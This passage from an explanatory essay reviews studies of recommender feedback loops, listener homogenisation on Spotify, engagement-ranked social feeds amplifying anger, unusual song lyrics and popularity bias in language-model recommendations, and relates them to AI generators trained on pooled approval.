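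These experiments show that a song can become more popular because it is already popular, even if listeners have no preference for typical songs. This happens partly because listeners see what others chose, whereas a rater who compares two AI answers privately does not see how others voted.

### Users who become more alike

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a recommender that keeps learning from choices it has influenced. The simulation had 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at each step. Each user then chose one item, based on their own taste and the item's place in the recommended list.

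The researchers measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both chose by the number at least one of them chose. If two users choose ten items each and have five in common, the result is 5/15, or one third. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the researchers compared the overlap with that under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

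When a recommender learned from users' choices only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect soon faded. When it learned again at every step, they became increasingly alike without benefiting correspondingly more from their choices. This happened with all four ordinary types of recommender tested, but not with random recommendations. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

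The type of recommender mattered most for users with different tastes. Recommending whatever was popular made randomly paired users the most alike, because everyone got the same list. Matching item features to each user's tastes had the smallest effect. The popularity recommender is the most similar to a generator trained on pooled approval, since neither distinguishes between users.

The results depend on the rules of the simulation, in which users' tastes never changed and users didn't tire of similar items. Chaney and colleagues expect the harm would be greater if the simulation accounted for people's preference for variety.

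The loop also distorts tests of accuracy. Developers often test a new recommender by checking whether it predicts past choices, but an older recommender influenced those choices. The test therefore favours systems that resemble the old one, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that users get more of what they like. In a preliminary trial, Chaney's team weighted the data to allow for the recommender's influence and found that this could make users better off and less alike.

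### Variety within one listener and across listeners

A recommender can narrow the range of what each person hears, or make different people hear the same things.

| Recommendations | Ann hears | Ben hears | Variety within each listener | Variety across listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched closely to each person | Comedy, comedy | News, news | Low | High |
| The same mixed list for everyone | Comedy, news | Comedy, news | High | Low |
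| The same kind of podcast for everyone | Comedy, comedy | Comedy, comedy | Low | Low |

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied how varied each user's listening was, using data on more than 100 million users. They placed songs that often appear in the same playlists close together on a kind of map, then measured how widely each user's songs were spread. For the vast majority of users, the songs they found themselves were more varied than the songs Spotify selected. Users whose listening became more varied over a year had also shifted towards choosing their own music.

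These are correlations, and people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want a change. The selected songs also included some from playlists made by human editors. Among equally active users, those with the most varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify and up to 35 points more likely to move from the free version to a paid one. A recommender trained only on immediate plays might not account for these longer-term differences.

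*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) measured both kinds of variety in a randomised experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, their home screens offered ten "Podcasts to Try". One group got recommendations based on each person's music listening history, and the other got the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country.

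Personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by 29%, from about 7.7 to 9.9 per 100 users. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, each person's streams were 11.5% less varied across categories such as comedy and true crime. But listeners differed more from one another, with variety across them rising by about 6%. The first row of the table shows the same pattern with Ann and Ben.

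Personalisation also changed who streamed podcasts, so the 11.5% figure is not a clean estimate of cause and effect. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group, and found that the variety of podcasts they streamed fell too. Variety also fell, though by less, among podcasts that people found elsewhere in the app. The experiment compared two kinds of recommendation, so it doesn't show how either would compare with having none.

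Other studies found mixed results. Holtz's team cite a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which a recommender left the variety of each person's purchases unchanged or increased it, but reduced variety across people. That experiment measured the spread of sales across products rather than categories. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who start using Spotify listen to a wider range of music. After adjusting for this wider range, it also found that their listening became less like other people's. *Follow the guides* (2021), also on music streaming, found that recommendations by algorithms and by editors could have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of user.

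A single generator trained on pooled approval could lose both the variety one person sees and the variety between people. Spotify's popularity lists offered ten podcasts, so one listener could still hear several kinds. A generator that has learned to favour the highest-scoring answer gives everyone much the same answer each time. Different prompts restore some variety, but they may not help much when many people make the same short request.

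If generators behave like the podcast recommender, training separate reward models for people with different tastes would make stories vary more from person to person, but each person might still get the same kind of story every time.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Systems that learn from clicks do not always favour smooth, inoffensive content. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether the user would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for at least two minutes. The researchers collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order,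 without knowing which feed each came from.

Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, participants rated the ranked feed's tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, then, ranking by predicted engagement served participants' considered preferences less well than chronological order did.

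An angry tweet may still be typical, because it may repeat a familiar complaint in familiar words. Nobody measured how predictable the tweets were or whether they were true. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that approval always favours pleasant content than against the idea that it favours the familiar.

The researchers also built an alternative feed from the tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer feed with a narrower range of opinion. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, whereas a platform could look for civil posts from the other side.

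Some kinds of engagement reflect people's values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match the users' stated values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from among these tended to express other values (−0.15). In a repeat of the study, the mismatch held for Democrats, while Republicans showed a slight match.

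People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41). Their replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue. According to a source that Epstein and colleagues cite, X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The algorithm may therefore treat arguments as a strong sign of interest and show people more posts to argue with. The researchers did not directly test whether this happens, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded.

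### Unusual songs

Music sales provide more direct evidence against a general preference for the typical. In *Are Atypical Things More Popular?*, Jonah Berger and Grant Packard (2018) found that songs were more popular when their lyrics differed more from the rest of their genre. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Climb the Charts, Write Lyrics That Stand Out*, they measured how much each of 1,879 songs from download charts in seven genres dealt with topics such as "fiery love", then compared each song's mix of topics with its genre's average. The result held even after they adjusted for the artist, radio airplay and the complexity of the language.

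A song with unusual lyrics may also be better in other ways. To control for this, Berger and Packard looked at 410 songs that appeared on two genre charts at once. A song generally ranked higher in the genre where its lyrics were more unusual. The song was identical on both charts, so its quality can't easily explain the difference.

The effect was modest. The Marketing Science Institute's *Insights on Popularity* reports a gain of one chart position for a 16% increase in how much a song's lyrics stood out. The effect was weaker in pop and dance, and it applied to what songs were about but not to their use of small words such as prepositions. All the songs had already charted, so the results don't show that unusual songs do better among all released songs.

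*What Makes Popular Culture Popular* analysed the sound of nearly 27,000 songs from Billboard's Hot 100, the main American chart. Songs that sounded too much like other recent hits were less likely to reach the top, and those that differed somewhat did best, which suggests that being different helps only up to a point. This resembles the finding that people like products to be novel but still recognisable.

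These results may differ from those for AI ratings because clicks and ratings capture different reactions. People often click before they have read or heard much, so a headline or title only has to interest them. A rater has to choose between two answers side by side, which may favour the easier one. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by collecting both clicks and ratings for the same items.

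Listeners also know what else is on the radio, so a song about an unusual subject stands out from the many love songs they have heard. But someone who rates two jokes about coffee doesn't see that the model has told thousands of other people the same joke, so they don't rate it lower for being common.

### Language models as recommenders

People can also use a language model as a recommender by asking it what to watch or read. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* reports that models without special training for the task often have less popularity bias than traditional recommenders, though they can also amplify it and introduce stereotypes. The bias may be smaller because a language model can read descriptions of what a user has enjoyed and suggest a little-known book with a similar theme or tone, even if hardly anyone has clicked on it.

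In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of films, music or books that people had liked and asked for 50 recommendations. GPT-4 matched or beat traditional recommenders while balancing novelty and variety. Both models did especially well for users with short histories, which give traditional recommenders little to learn from.

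The models that Di Palma and colleagues tested are now old, and their test for popularity bias was not demanding. They kept only items that at least ten people had chosen, which removed the most obscure ones, and left out any recommendation they couldn't match to an item in their data. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared how often less popular items appeared among models' right and wrong predictions, and concluded that language models still have popularity bias.

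A language model may also favour widely discussed films, because it learns mostly from text, where some films get far more discussion than the size of their audiences would suggest. Tests that define popularity by how many people chose an item on a platform would partly miss this bias. It should be strongest when a user asks for a good film without mentioning their tastes. Like Spotify's popularity lists, the model then relies only on general patterns, but it may name one film instead of ten.
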